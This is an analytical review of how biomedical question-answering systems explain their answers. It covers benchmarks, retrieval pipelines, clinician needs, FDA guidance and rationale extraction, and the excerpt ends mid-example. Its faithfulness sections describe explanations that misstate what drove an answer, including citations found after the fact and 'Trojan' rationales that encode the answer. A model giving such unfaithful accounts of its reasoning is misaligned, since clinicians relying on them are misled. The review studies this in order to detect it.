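# Explaining answers from biomedical question-answering systems: what clinicians need and what current methods provide

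## How biomedical question-answering systems work and how they explain themselves

A biomedical question-answering system is software that answers medical questions in words. The answer may come from documents it retrieves, from what a language model learned in training, or from both. Clinicians use these systems for questions that come up during care, such as whether two drugs can be taken together, which test to order next, or what dose suits a patient with failing kidneys. Most current systems also give an explanation, which is anything attached to the answer to justify it, such as a quoted passage or a list of references.

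Explanations matter because a clinician often cannot tell from the answer alone whether it is right. *Trustworthy Medical Question Answering* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists explainability as one of six dimensions of trustworthiness, along with factuality, robustness, fairness, safety and calibration (how well a system's confidence matches its accuracy). But partly because of how these systems work, a convincing explanation may be wrong about how the answer was produced, and even an accurate one may not help the clinician treat the patient.

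### From yes/no answers to free text

Early systems answered narrow questions over PubMed, a search engine for biomedical articles. BioASQ, an annual competition, shaped much of the early research. Its first tasks, according to *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025), were to sort documents under standard subject headings and to answer questions with fragments of text from scientific articles. *PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) describes two phases in the question-answering task. In the first, a system retrieves relevant documents, and in the second it uses documents to produce a yes or no, a short fact, a list or a summary. The question sets are small because experts write them. The 2019 edition had 2,747 questions for training and 500 for testing.

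Jin and colleagues got round the shortage by using PubMed articles with questions for titles. They found about 760,000, of which about 120,000 had an abstract in labelled parts, ending in a conclusion that answers the title. The title serves as the question, the rest of the abstract as the evidence, and the conclusion as the hidden answer. One item asks whether statins before surgery reduce atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, after coronary artery bypass grafting. In that study, atrial fibrillation occurred in 16% of patients on statins and 33% of the others. The conclusion was that statins seem to help, so the label is "yes".

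Two medical students labelled 1,000 such items "yes", "no" or "maybe". One could read the conclusion, while the other had to reason from the rest of the abstract. They dropped any item they could not agree on. In a sample of 200 items, 96.5% required reasoning about quantities, most often a comparison between groups of patients. The best model in 2019, a version of BioBERT (a language model trained further on biomedical articles), got 68.1% right, compared with 78.0% for a single human and 55.2% for always answering "yes".

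That model turned a question and an abstract into three probabilities and picked the largest, without explaining its answer. Large language models write their answers in sentences, so the form of the answer no longer has to be fixed in advance, and they can answer without being given a document. Researchers have adapted the older datasets for these models. *MedCite* (2025) and *SEMA-RAG* (2026) both use 500 PubMedQA questions without their abstracts, so that a system must find its own evidence. *MedCite* does the same with 618 yes/no questions from BioASQ.

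PubMedQA is closer to practice, but it counts an answer as correct when it matches what one group of researchers concluded from their own data. A system that finds a larger trial with the opposite result and answers accordingly may be marked wrong.

### One question through a retrieval-augmented system

In retrieval-augmented generation, a system fetches documents and gives them to a language model, which writes the answer. Designs differ, but if a surgeon types in the statin question, a typical system goes through these steps.

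1. Long before the surgeon's question, the operator has split a library of articles into passages of perhaps a few hundred words. A program has converted each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get similar lists.
2. The same program converts the question. The system compares the question's list with every passage's list, usually by the cosine of the angle between them, and keeps the closest few dozen. Many systems also run an ordinary keyword search in which rare terms such as "fibrillation" count for more than common ones.
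3. A slower model reads each surviving passage together with the question and scores how relevant it is. The top five or ten go forward.
4. The software assembles a prompt: the question, the numbered passages, and an instruction to answer from them and to cite them by number.
5. The language model writes the answer piece by piece. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next word or fragment of a word, given the question q, the passages d and whatever it has written so far. The probability of a whole answer y is the product of these steps: P(y | q, d) = ∏ₜ P(yₜ | q, d, y₁ … yₜ₋₁).
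6. The software turns the passage numbers into links to the articles. Some systems leave citation until this point, and search for a source for each sentence after the model has written it.

Errors can enter at any of these steps. If the search misses the largest trial, the passages given to the model will not include it. The fifth step matters most for explanation. The model's probabilities depend on its training as well as the passages, so it may cite a passage it did not use. A model that learned in training that statins prevent atrial fibrillation might write the same sentence with the passage deleted. When the software looks for a source only after the sentence is written, that search cannot have contributed to the sentence.

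OpenEvidence is the most important system of this type in American practice. Martyniuk and McNeil's *OpenEvidence* (2026) describes it as a search aid that takes clinical questions or patient details in ordinary language and, according to the company, gives answers with references. According to Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026), it is free to licensed US clinicians, earns its money from drug and device advertising, and licenses articles from journals including NEJM and JAMA.

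### Four kinds of explanation

An extracted passage, which researchers call a rationale, is a piece of the input text that the system shows as the basis for its answer. For the statin question, it would be the sentence with the two percentages, which a surgeon can read in a few seconds.

A word-importance score is a number meant to show how much an input word contributed to the answer. Interfaces usually display the scores as colour, with darker shades for higher scores. Some methods compute the scores by deleting words and observing how the output changes. Others take them from the model's attention weights, the internal numbers that determine how much each word draws on every other word as the model processes the text. Researchers disagree about whether attention weights measure contribution at all.

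Written reasoning, also called chain-of-thought, is the step-by-step text that a language model writes with its answer. It reads much like a colleague thinking aloud. The model generates this text word by word, just as it generates the answer, so the text does not directly show the model's computation.

A citation points from a statement to a source. It takes more work to use than a passage because the reader has to open the source and find the relevant part. The source may also exist without supporting the statement. *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties* (Lotan, Omar and colleagues, 2026) confirmed no fabricated references among 4,979, but did not examine whether the references supported the clinical claims.

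### Four properties that can come apart

Faithfulness is how far an explanation reflects what drove the model's answer. Researchers test it by intervening on the model. In an ablation test, they remove something the explanation names and check whether the answer changes. In a hint test, they add a cue to the question and check whether the model follows it and whether the explanation mentions it. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to readers, and researchers can measure it by asking them. An explanation can have either property without the other, because readers can't see the model's workings and judge the explanation by whether it makes medical sense.

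A cited source supports a statement when the source, read alone, establishes that statement. Someone can check this by reading the source, without examining the model. Appropriate reliance means that the clinician accepts the system's advice when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is over-reliance. To measure appropriate reliance, a study must observe people making decisions when some of the system's answers are right and some are wrong.

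An invented case shows how much the four can differ. A physician asks whether she can give trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic, to a patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin and has an uncomplicated bladder infection. The system answers yes, at the usual dose. This is bad advice because the antibiotic strengthens the effect of warfarin and can cause serious bleeding. Suppose the words "uncomplicated bladder infection" determined the answer, because the drug is a standard treatment for this condition, and the word "warfarin" had no influence.

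In the first case, the system explains its answer by colouring words, with "uncomplicated bladder infection" dark and "warfarin" blank. This explanation is faithful because it correctly shows that the system ignored "warfarin". A reader who could interpret the colours would be alarmed by the blank, but this physician doesn't understand them, so she ignores them and follows the system's wrong advice on what to prescribe. The explanation also cites no source and did not convince her.

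In another version of this example, the system replaces the colours with a fluent paragraph arguing that a three-day course is too short to affect the patient's clotting. The clinician finds this persuasive and prescribes the course. The explanation is plausible, but its argument is false, no source supports it, and it played no part in producing the answer.

Or the system might add a sentence giving the usual dose and cite a guideline that states that dose. The citation supports the sentence, but the system found the guideline after writing the answer. The physician can see that a dosing table isn't evidence about warfarin, but she is running late and prescribes anyway.

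In the last version, the citation links to a trial of a skin cream. The trial doesn't support the answer, wouldn't convince a reader and had no influence on the model. But the mismatch is so obvious that the clinician becomes suspicious, looks up the interaction and chooses another antibiotic. The explanation has led her to rely on the system appropriately, though it fails on every other criterion. It would count as a complete success in a study that measured only her decision.

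### Examination scores, disputed comparisons and everyday use

If accuracy tests could identify a system that was nearly always right, clinicians would have less need to inspect its explanations. The usual test has been MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination. Bruce (2026) reported in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* that OpenEvidence's Darwin model became the first system to score 100% on MedQA in September 2026. A later system can at best match that score, even if it is much better at medicine.

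*Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes a study that tried to go beyond examinations, and the dispute that followed. Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone published the study in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026. They compared two clinical products, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with three general models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. One part used 500 questions from MedQA and HealthBench, a health benchmark, with three AI models as judges. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* notes that OpenAI, which makes GPT-5.2, also created HealthBench. Peer reviewers objected that general models may have seen the benchmark answers in training. So the researchers added 100 questions based on real physician queries, and three physicians from a pool of twelve judged each response without knowing which system had written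 it. The general models outperformed the clinical products on all three sets of questions.

OpenEvidence demanded a retraction. It argued that the benchmark data were contaminated and alleged that the researchers had an undisclosed conflict of interest because they had asked for access to its system to build a competing product. Oermann stood by the results and replied that the team had disclosed its interests as the journal requires. A later preprint found that OpenEvidence outperformed the general models, but the company had helped develop and carry out the data collection and had paid the physicians who rated the answers.

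Two outside experts, Marzyeh Ghassemi and Adam Rodman, thought the physician-rated questions were the most compelling part of the Nature Medicine study. That seems right, but Ghassemi also notes that general models are more fluent and conversational, which helps them in a holistic ranking. The physicians may therefore have been partly rewarding plausibility. The full set of 100 questions is also not public, so others cannot rerun the test. Feng (2026) has since released a public benchmark of real queries in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, which should make future disputes easier to settle.

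Clinicians already use these systems. In October 2026 JAMA published *Clinician Use of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Clinical Information Platform*, by Patel, Finlayson and colleagues, the first large study of who uses such a tool and for what. It covers 952,008 verified US clinicians, 556,200 of them physicians, who sent OpenEvidence about 271 million questions between January 2024 and June 2026, according to Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026). Monthly users rose from 355 to 703,265. The researchers used a language model to classify the questions and found that 51.9% concerned clinical decisions and only 13.9% concerned diagnosis, as Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports.

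Researchers at Harvard and Brigham and Women's Hospital led the study with federal funding, but three of the authors are OpenEvidence employees, and the JAMA Network licenses its content to the company, as Jeannot (2026) points out in *OpenEvidence*. These ties call for some caution, though they matter less for user counts than they would for a claim about quality. The study makes no such claim and did not measure whether the answers were right or what happened to the patients. Independent work is scarce. The systematic review *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform* found only 11 studies, and it lists among the platform's limitations that it can misinterpret sources it cites accurately.

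According to Nonalgorithmic, many of the questions concerned a field other than the asker's own, from 35% in the specialty with the lowest share to 88% in emergency medicine, which had the highest. A cardiologist asking about a skin disease has much less experience to check the answer against than when asking about statins, and so relies more on the explanation that comes with it. In an editorial published with the study, Khera, Bibbins-Domingo and Ross caution that a reference does not guarantee that the answer represents the source correctly or that the source is relevant to the patient.

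## What a clinician needs from a justification

Clinicians often tell researchers that they want explanations, but that wish is too general for a developer to test a system against. The way clinicians work gives a first idea of what an explanation has to do. *What Would it Take to get Biomedical QA Systems into Practice?* (Kell, Marshall and colleagues, 2021) summarises older research on how clinicians in primary care look things up. They have about one question for every two patients, and they pursue only half of these questions because they are short of time or doubt that an answer exists. When they do search, they usually spend less than three minutes.

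Many clinicians use Google, which gives little weight to the rigour of the evidence when ranking pages. Others ask a colleague, who answers quickly but may be wrong or offer a personal opinion. A question-answering system has to compete with both, so if checking its explanation takes ten minutes, most clinicians will probably skip the check or stop using the system.

### Six criteria and one infection

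Kell and colleagues propose six criteria for a system that clinicians could trust and act on. They phrase each one as a question about the whole system, but it also suggests a way to check a single answer.

| Criterion | What to check in a single answer |
|---|---|
| Reliable sources | The source is a sound guideline or systematic review, where one exists, and the clinician can see which |
| Guidance | The answer recommends an action and names whose recommendation it is |
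| Local applicability | The drug, test or service is available where the clinician works, and local practice does not differ |
| Sufficient rationale | The clinician can read enough of the source to confirm that the answer matches it |
| Conflicting evidence | Where good sources disagree, the clinician sees the disagreement, with the most rigorous source first |
| Uncertainty | The clinician can see what is unknown, and the system gives no recommendation when evidence is missing or poor |

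Their main example is the question "Which antibiotic should I use for urinary tract infections?" A system built to return short facts might answer "trimethoprim 200mg". This is reasonable, and an examiner might mark it correct, but a doctor can't safely prescribe from it. She doesn't know whether it comes from a national guideline or from one expert's editorial. The dose may differ for a child or for someone with impaired kidneys. The best drug depends on which bacteria are resistant in her area, and that changes over time. Some patients may not need an antibiotic at all. Even if the system took all of this into account, the doctor can't tell from its answer.

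Kell and colleagues quote the 2019 guideline from NICE, which produces national health guidelines in the UK. It recommends nitrofurantoin if the patient's estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), a measure of how well the kidneys filter the blood, is at least 45 ml per minute. The dose is 100 mg in a modified-release form twice a day for three days or, if that form is unavailable, 50 mg four times a day. A doctor can check this condition against a blood test instead of taking the answer on trust. If her patient's eGFR is 38, she can see within seconds that the advice doesn't apply. The date also helps, because NICE revises its guidelines and the advice may have changed.

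Kell and colleagues favour rationales that quote the source over ones that paraphrase it. If a doctor asks what dose of flucloxacillin to prescribe for a five-year-old, the system can show the passage that gives the dose. They cite earlier research in which users preferred a paragraph to a short phrase, because the surrounding text let them check that the answer fitted its source. When an answer draws on several sources, the system may have to write a summary, which makes the answer harder to check.

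Local applicability and uncertainty tend to arise together. Suppose a clinician in Nottingham asks whether men on long-term hormone treatment for prostate cancer should have regular bone-density scans, and the system finds a guideline from a hospital in Wirral, in another part of England. Scanners may be harder to get in Nottingham, so the system should tell the clinician that the guideline may not apply there. If a search finds no relevant studies on whether speech therapy helps with slurred speech after a brain injury, the useful answer is that nobody knows. A plain yes or no would also hide disagreement between reviews, as on spinal manipulation for headaches, where Kell and colleagues point to one review in favour and two that judged the evidence inconclusive.

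Kell and colleagues also ask for "faithfulness", but they mean that an answer should match its source. They ask for openness about how a system chooses its answers, yet none of the six criteria tests whether an explanation reflects how the model reached its answer. A system could meet all six by citing a guideline it found after writing the answer. This may be good enough for a doctor with three minutes, because if the guideline is sound, current and right for her patient, she can act on it whatever happened inside the model. The criteria are a proposal, and Kell and colleagues say that researchers still need to test whether meeting them makes a system more useful.

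### Rating the evidence, and how early systems scored

A system needs a way to rank evidence so that it can assess whether a source is reliable and which of two conflicting sources deserves more weight. Many guideline panels use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which rates confidence in a finding as high, moderate, low or very low. A panel rates the whole body of evidence on one outcome, such as stroke or death, rather than a single paper. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. The panel lowers the rating if flaws in the studies probably biased the results, if the studies disagree, if their patients or treatments differ from the ones in question, if the estimate is imprecise, or if unfavourable results seem to have gone unpublished. It can raise the rating of observational evidence,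 for example if the effect is very large. The panel decides separately how strongly to recommend a treatment, because that also depends on harms, costs and what patients value. A system that displays a panel's rating gives the clinician a judgement that would take her days to reach herself, but she still needs to check a rating that a language model has assigned by itself.

Few early systems came close to meeting the six criteria. *Question answering systems for health professionals at the point of care* (Kell, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 79 studies of such systems and scored each system as completely, partially or not meeting each criterion. Only eight systems completely met any criterion. Five used reliable sources and two gave a sufficient rationale. One resolved conflicting evidence, and it was also the only one to communicate uncertainty. None stated a level of confidence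 in its answers or sources. Most offered at least partial clinical guidance, but very few took account of where the clinician worked. Only seven studies reported any evaluation by users. The reviewers judged 85% of the systems to have a high risk of bias, mainly because researchers had developed and tested them on questions that were too simple or that no health professional had asked.

These scores are for older systems. The reviewers searched the literature in February 2023, before large numbers of clinicians used products such as OpenEvidence, and only nine of the studies used pretrained language models. A current system that cites guidelines and answers in sentences would probably do better on sources, guidance and rationale. Improvement on local applicability is less certain, because a system can't adapt its answer to a hospital it has no information about. Kell, Roberts and colleagues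 also applied criteria that members of their own team had written, though at least two people assessed each study.

### What clinicians ask for

Most recent studies of what clinicians want concern other kinds of software, especially risk alerts, which monitor a patient's record and warn, for example, that the patient may soon deteriorate. These alerts appear without anyone asking a question, and the usual explanation is a ranking of measurements such as heart rate and temperature. The studies are therefore reasonable evidence about when clinicians want reasons, but weaker evidence about what a good citation looks like.

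For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 doctors and nurses in Australian intensive care about a risk alert that warns of deterioration up to eight hours ahead. Six said the need for explanation depended on the complexity of the patient or the decision. One nurse saw less need for it when allocating a bed than when diagnosing a pneumonia that might be confused with chronic lung disease. Two participants thought junior staff needed explanations more because they had less experience. The researchers concluded that senior staff would mostly look at an explanation when the alert contradicted their own view or gave them new information. They also expected the need for explanations to fade as users became familiar with a tool and found it accurate.

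A study of treatment advice comes closer to question answering. In *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, Cooper, Haroon and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 general practitioners, geriatricians, nurses and pharmacists in the UK about a hypothetical tool that would recommend treatments for patients with several long-term conditions. Many considered an invented patient who needs an antidepressant on top of her other medicines. Eleven of the 20 would be comfortable trusting a recommendation that matched their usual practice. Nine said they would have more confidence in a recommendation if the tool explained it, especially if the advice was unfamiliar.

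One general practitioner in that study wanted the tool to show whether Janet's risk of bleeding on sertraline and aspirin was greater than the cardiovascular risk from the weight gain or raised blood pressure that another drug might cause. He could then go through the same trade-off with her. This request is much easier to test than "transparency", because a reviewer can check whether an answer compares the two risks. However, most participants had little or no experience of AI in health care, so they were predicting how they would react.

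Clinicians often ask question-answering systems about fields other than their own, as the JAMA study of OpenEvidence found, so unfamiliar advice is common. On those questions, a senior specialist is in much the same position as a junior doctor. She may not know enough to disagree with the answer, so she can't rely on disagreement to prompt her to read the explanation.

Clinicians agree less about the form a justification should take. Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, surveyed 57 clinicians, mostly from intensive care and emergency medicine, at one US health system and interviewed 11. They showed the interviewees pairs of mock alerts that suggested a different intravenous fluid. Seven preferred a full explanation with a link to the study behind it, and two wanted a brief message with a link. The alerts in each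 pair differed in several ways, so the interviews don't show whether the length or the link determined these preferences. In Rahman and colleagues' interviews, seven of 14 wanted explanations to be simple, concise and optional, and six wanted to know how certain the prediction was or how it might be biased.

Clinicians have mixed views of technical explanations. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) showed 15 German cardiovascular professionals three explanations of a predicted risk of worsening heart failure. Most preferred a chart of how much each laboratory value contributed. They also saw some use in a statement of which values would have to change for the prediction to change, but found a short if-then rule too superficial. No format was enough alone, and the researchers suggest a quick overview with more detail on request. In *Advancing Human-Centered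 AI in Clinical Decision Support*, Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026) tested another risk-prediction prototype with 16 people who provide HIV care. These participants wanted explanations that suggested actions they could take, and they stressed patients' social circumstances, which were central to their own judgement of risk. *Clinician perspectives on explainability in AI-driven closed-loop neurotechnology* concerns devices that respond to brain activity, again not question answering. Only three of the 20 clinicians in that study spontaneously showed interest in formal methods such as rankings of important inputs.

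A short answer with a link to the evidence would satisfy most of these people. One nurse in Darla and colleagues' study asked for just that, so that she could open the studies when she had time. But a busy clinician may never open them, and would then be reassured by the link without knowing what the studies found.

### Trust, reliability and satisfaction

Of the 57 clinicians in Darla and colleagues' survey, 79% agreed that understanding an AI system's outputs increases trust, while only 47% agreed that AI provides reliable insights. The researchers take the gap to mean that clinicians' trust depends on transparency. That is plausible, but the first statement is about how explanations affect clinicians, while the second is about AI in general. The remaining 53% did not all think AI unreliable, since the median answer was neutral.

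More trust is also desirable only when the system is reliable. If understanding an output raises trust whether or not the output is right, explanations will increase over-reliance along with appropriate reliance. The respondents seem aware of this danger, because 79% also agreed that over-reliance on AI poses risks to patients. Their trust fell from 75% for a stable patient on a ward to 44% for a critically ill one.

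Rahman and colleagues' interviews show that clinicians who want an explanation can easily come to want agreement instead. Twelve of the 14 participants said or implied that they trust a tool more when it matches their own thinking. The researchers showed them cases in which two methods explained the same alert differently, which didn't trouble them much as long as the alert was accurate. But every alert they saw was correct, so we can't tell from this study whether a familiar-looking explanation would have led them to accept a false alert.

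The little evidence on language models' answers is consistent with this. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, physicians assessed answers to complex medical dilemmas, and their satisfaction did not correlate with objective measures of citation quality. The researchers conclude that one shouldn't count on physicians to act as gatekeepers for such information. In *Do I Trust the AI?*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 37 physicians score and rank analyses of nine clinical cases, some by language models and some by other physicians. The physicians saw models with higher benchmark scores as more capable, but the gain in perceived capability shrank as the scores rose. Physicians may value things that benchmarks leave out, or they may find it hard to tell a very good model from a slightly better one. Either way, clinicians are the right people to ask about when an explanation should appear and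 how long it should be, but the quality of its sources needs a separate check.

### The case against requiring explanations

Some researchers doubt that clinicians need explanations from these systems at all. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that current methods can't reliably explain a decision about an individual patient, and that thorough validation is a more direct way to earn trust. They worry that users often can't tell whether an explanation makes sense and fall back on intuition. If a program highlights the kidney on a scan, for example, the doctor still doesn't know what the program detected there. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi thinks explanations should be used behind the scenes to audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases.

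Babic and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, object to explanations that developers add after the fact. A second, simpler model produces the explanation, but the original model, which nobody can interpret, still makes the decision. Babic and colleagues say this gives the user "ersatz understanding" (quoted in Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*).

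Doctors prescribe paracetamol and many antidepressants without fully knowing how they work, because trials have shown that they are effective. The philosopher Alex John London argues on similar grounds that accuracy should come before explainability, since a less accurate tool harms patients however well they or their doctors understand it. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 publications on whether clinical AI needs to be explainable and found no consensus and no trend towards one.

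Critics of the drug comparison reply that a drug's effects usually carry over from a trial to another hospital, while a model's accuracy may not. One model for detecting eye disease outperformed specialists during development but struggled in a hospital in Thailand where poor lighting made many photographs unusable. Blackman and Veerapen answer that clinicians can anticipate such failures if developers disclose how they trained and tested the model, and that a wrong output can still come with a plausible explanation. The eye-disease example seems to support them, because explaining the model's output would not have made the photographs usable.

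The stronger replies concern errors that validation misses. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* that a hospital can have both validation and explanation. They accept that a single pixel in a scan means nothing, but note that entries in a patient's record have a clear meaning. If a program shows that body mass index and glucose drove its prediction, a doctor can judge whether that is sensible and report it if it isn't. Developers can also discard a model with implausible reasons before they spend money on a trial. Cinà and colleagues admit that people readily believe explanations that confirm their own views. They compare this to the misuse of p-values, which calls for better training rather than abandoning significance tests. But p-values are still commonly misused, so the comparison is less reassuring than they intend.

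Clinicians themselves raise accountability and conversations with patients more often. Sixteen of Cooper and colleagues' 20 participants insisted that an experienced clinician and an informed patient must oversee any decision. Three worried about their legal position if they went against the software, while two thought that a recorded rationale could help them defend a decision. Blackman and Veerapen compare AI tools with clinical guidelines and argue that a clinician does not breach her duty of care by using a tool that can't provide explanations. But a good guideline names its authors and cites its evidence, so the comparison is at least as good an argument for showing sources. To consent to treatment, Janet needs to know her risk of bleeding, but not how the software weighed her blood pressure.

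Much of this dispute concerns models that make one kind of prediction, and question answering differs in two ways. A hospital can count how often a sepsis model is right about its own patients, but a question-answering system may face a question that no test included. A high average score is then weak evidence that the answer is correct. The other difference is that a clinician can check the answer against a guideline without knowing anything about the model.

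Whether an explanation helps her depends on whether it looks different when the answer is wrong. Suppose that a system answers 95% of questions correctly, so that the odds are 19 to 1 in favour of any given answer. By Bayes' rule, the odds after she reads a convincing explanation are:

odds(right | convincing) = odds(right) × P(convincing | right) / P(convincing | wrong)

If explanations are convincing for 90% of both right and wrong answers, the fraction equals 1 and the odds stay at 19 to 1, so she has learned nothing, though she may well feel surer. If explanations are convincing for 90% of right answers but only 30% of wrong ones, a convincing explanation raises the odds to 57 to 1. An unconvincing one lowers them to about 2.7 to 1, so she has good reason to look further. These numbers are invented, but the disagreement between Ghassemi and Cinà is largely about which case is closer to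 the truth. Experiments on clinicians' decisions can help settle it.

### What US law asks

In the United States, developers have a legal reason to explain their systems' recommendations. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) device rules don't apply to it. The software must meet four criteria. The first three are that it doesn't analyse medical images or signals, that it works with medical information, and that it supports or provides recommendations to a health professional. The fourth is that the developer intends the professional to be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software when diagnosing or treating a patient.

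The FDA gives its current interpretation of the law in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January to replace a version from earlier that month. The guidance is not binding, and developers may satisfy the law in other ways. For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the software's purpose, its intended users and patients, and the information it needs. It should also describe in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm, with what data and what results, and identify its sources, for example a guideline with its date or version. For the patient at hand, it should point out relevant unknowns such as missing data. The FDA also warns against information overload and suggests putting the most decision-relevant information first, with further detail available, much as the clinicians in the interviews asked.

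In an FDA example similar to the urinary-infection question, a program suggests a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. A single recommendation would normally fail the third criterion, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other criteria. An answer that said only "trimethoprim 200mg" would probably still fail the fourth criterion, because it would give the doctor nothing to review.

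It is harder to say what a language model must show. The FDA thinks it helps if the professional can see how the software applied its logic to the patient, for instance by matching the patient's data to the criteria in a guideline. A rule-based program can display the rule it used, but a language model has no such rule, and its written reasoning may not reflect how it reached the answer. The FDA mentions AI techniques as an approach that a developer might have to summarise, but Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's commentary, lists AI among the subjects the guidance does not address. A developer could argue that good citations are a sufficient basis for review, since the professional can read them and decide for herself.

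The FDA holds that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not meet the fourth criterion for the exclusion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. It adds that people under time pressure are more prone to automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on an automated system's suggestions. In a presentation by FDA staff, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), the examples of regulated devices include alarms for sepsis and for signs of deterioration, so an alert like the one Rahman and colleagues studied would probably count as a device. Covington points out that the FDA has not said when a decision becomes time-critical. It is unclear, for example, whether an emergency physician who looks up a dose with the patient in front of her is making a time-critical decision. Even in primary care, where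 few decisions are that urgent, the usual search lasts under three minutes.

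## Extracting the passage that supports an answer

An extracted passage, or rationale, is the quickest kind of explanation to check against its source, because even a busy clinician can read two sentences of a trial report. What the passage shows about the model depends largely on whether the system selected it before or after it produced an answer.

### Three ways to pair a passage with an answer

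The first design selects a passage and then answers from that passage alone. It goes back to Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*. Their system consists of two neural networks. The generator reads the whole text and marks each word as kept or dropped, and the encoder makes a prediction from the kept words. Nobody shows the system what a good rationale looks like. The two networks train together to minimise a cost:

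cost = ‖enc(z, x) − y‖² + λ₁‖z‖ + λ₂ Σₜ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

In this formula, x is the text, y is the correct answer, and zₜ is 1 if the generator keeps word t and 0 if it drops it. The first term is the encoder's error when it works from the kept words. The second adds λ₁ for every word kept. The third adds λ₂ for every switch between keeping and dropping, so the penalty is lower for phrases than for the same number of scattered words. For example, three adjacent words in the middle of a text add 3λ₁ + 2λ₂, while three isolated ones add 3λ₁ + 6λ₂.

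Lei and colleagues tested the system on beer reviews, where the rationale for a rating of appearance should come from sentences about appearance. About 96% of the words the system selected came from those sentences, compared with 81% for a model based on attention weights.

Medical versions often train the two stages separately, because doctors have marked passages that can be used to train the first stage. The main example is Evidence Inference, where the task is to determine from a report of a randomised trial whether a treatment significantly increased an outcome, significantly decreased it or made no significant difference. In the system that DeYoung, Lehman and colleagues (2020) built for *Evidence Inference 2.0*, one model scores every sentence of the report, and a second receives only the question and the top-scoring sentence.

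A system can also answer first and find the supporting passage afterwards. *UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (Arvan, Haeri and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach to questions about hospital records. A language model drafts several answers that cite sentences from the record. It then uses these drafts to class each sentence as essential, supplementary or not relevant, and writes a final answer from the essential ones. Arvan and colleagues argue that it is easier to judge which sentences an answer relied on than to judge relevance in the abstract. However, the model makes this judgement by reading its own drafts, and the method does not test whether deleting a sentence changes the answer.

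In the third design, the system copies sentences from the source into the answer word for word, and a language model writes only the text that connects them.

### What selecting first guarantees

Only the first design guarantees that the answer depended on the passage, in the sense that the second model saw no other part of the document. If a system drafts its answer from the whole text, the passage it finds later may not have influenced that answer. Outside its connecting text, a verbatim answer can't contain a fact that is missing from the source, but the reader doesn't know why the system chose those sentences.

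Even the first guarantee is weaker than it looks, because the selector has access to the whole text. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (2021) gives a counterexample. Suppose the selector works out the answer itself, then keeps the first word of the text if the answer is positive and the first two words if it is negative. The second model can then get the answer by counting words, so its output depends entirely on the rationale even though the rationale doesn't explain the answer.

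Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, call this a Trojan explanation. They also describe a "dominant selector", which decides from one passage and forwards another that will lead the second model to the same conclusion. This is harder to notice because the displayed passage may make sense. For example, a selector might learn that trials of a certain type of drug usually succeed, and forward any favourable sentence.

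Jacovi and Goldberg tested for such leaks by training a separate model to predict a system's decisions from only the positions of the kept words. On Evidence Inference, this model was right 38.9% of the time for one select-first system and 33.5% for Lei and colleagues' design, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. The leak was larger in some tests on reviews. As Jacovi and Goldberg say, this does not prove that the system's second model used the signal, and on trial reports there was little signal to use. They propose predicting from the full text first, then selecting a passage and checking that the same model reaches the same answer from the passage alone. The passage then counts as evidence for the decision, without any claim that the decision came from it.

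The second model may be able to answer without the passage, by drawing on the question and its training. DeYoung, Lehman and colleagues gave a classifier only the question, with no trial report, and it scored 0.511 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights the three possible answers equally and has a maximum of 1.

### Removing the passage, and keeping nothing else

Developers can test a rationale by ablation. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, assembled a benchmark of seven datasets in which people had marked the supporting text. It scores agreement with those people separately from faithfulness, for which it has two measures:

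comprehensiveness = m(x)ⱼ − m(x∖r)ⱼ

sufficiency = m(x)ⱼ − m(r)ⱼ

Here m(x)ⱼ is the probability that the model assigns to its answer j given the whole text x. The other two terms are the probabilities of the same answer given the text without the rationale r, and given r alone. A faithful rationale should have high comprehensiveness, because removing it lowers the probability of the answer, and sufficiency close to zero, because the rationale alone gives nearly the same probability as the whole text.

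Take an invented abstract of four sentences:

1. We randomly assigned 400 adults having hip surgery to melatonin or placebo.
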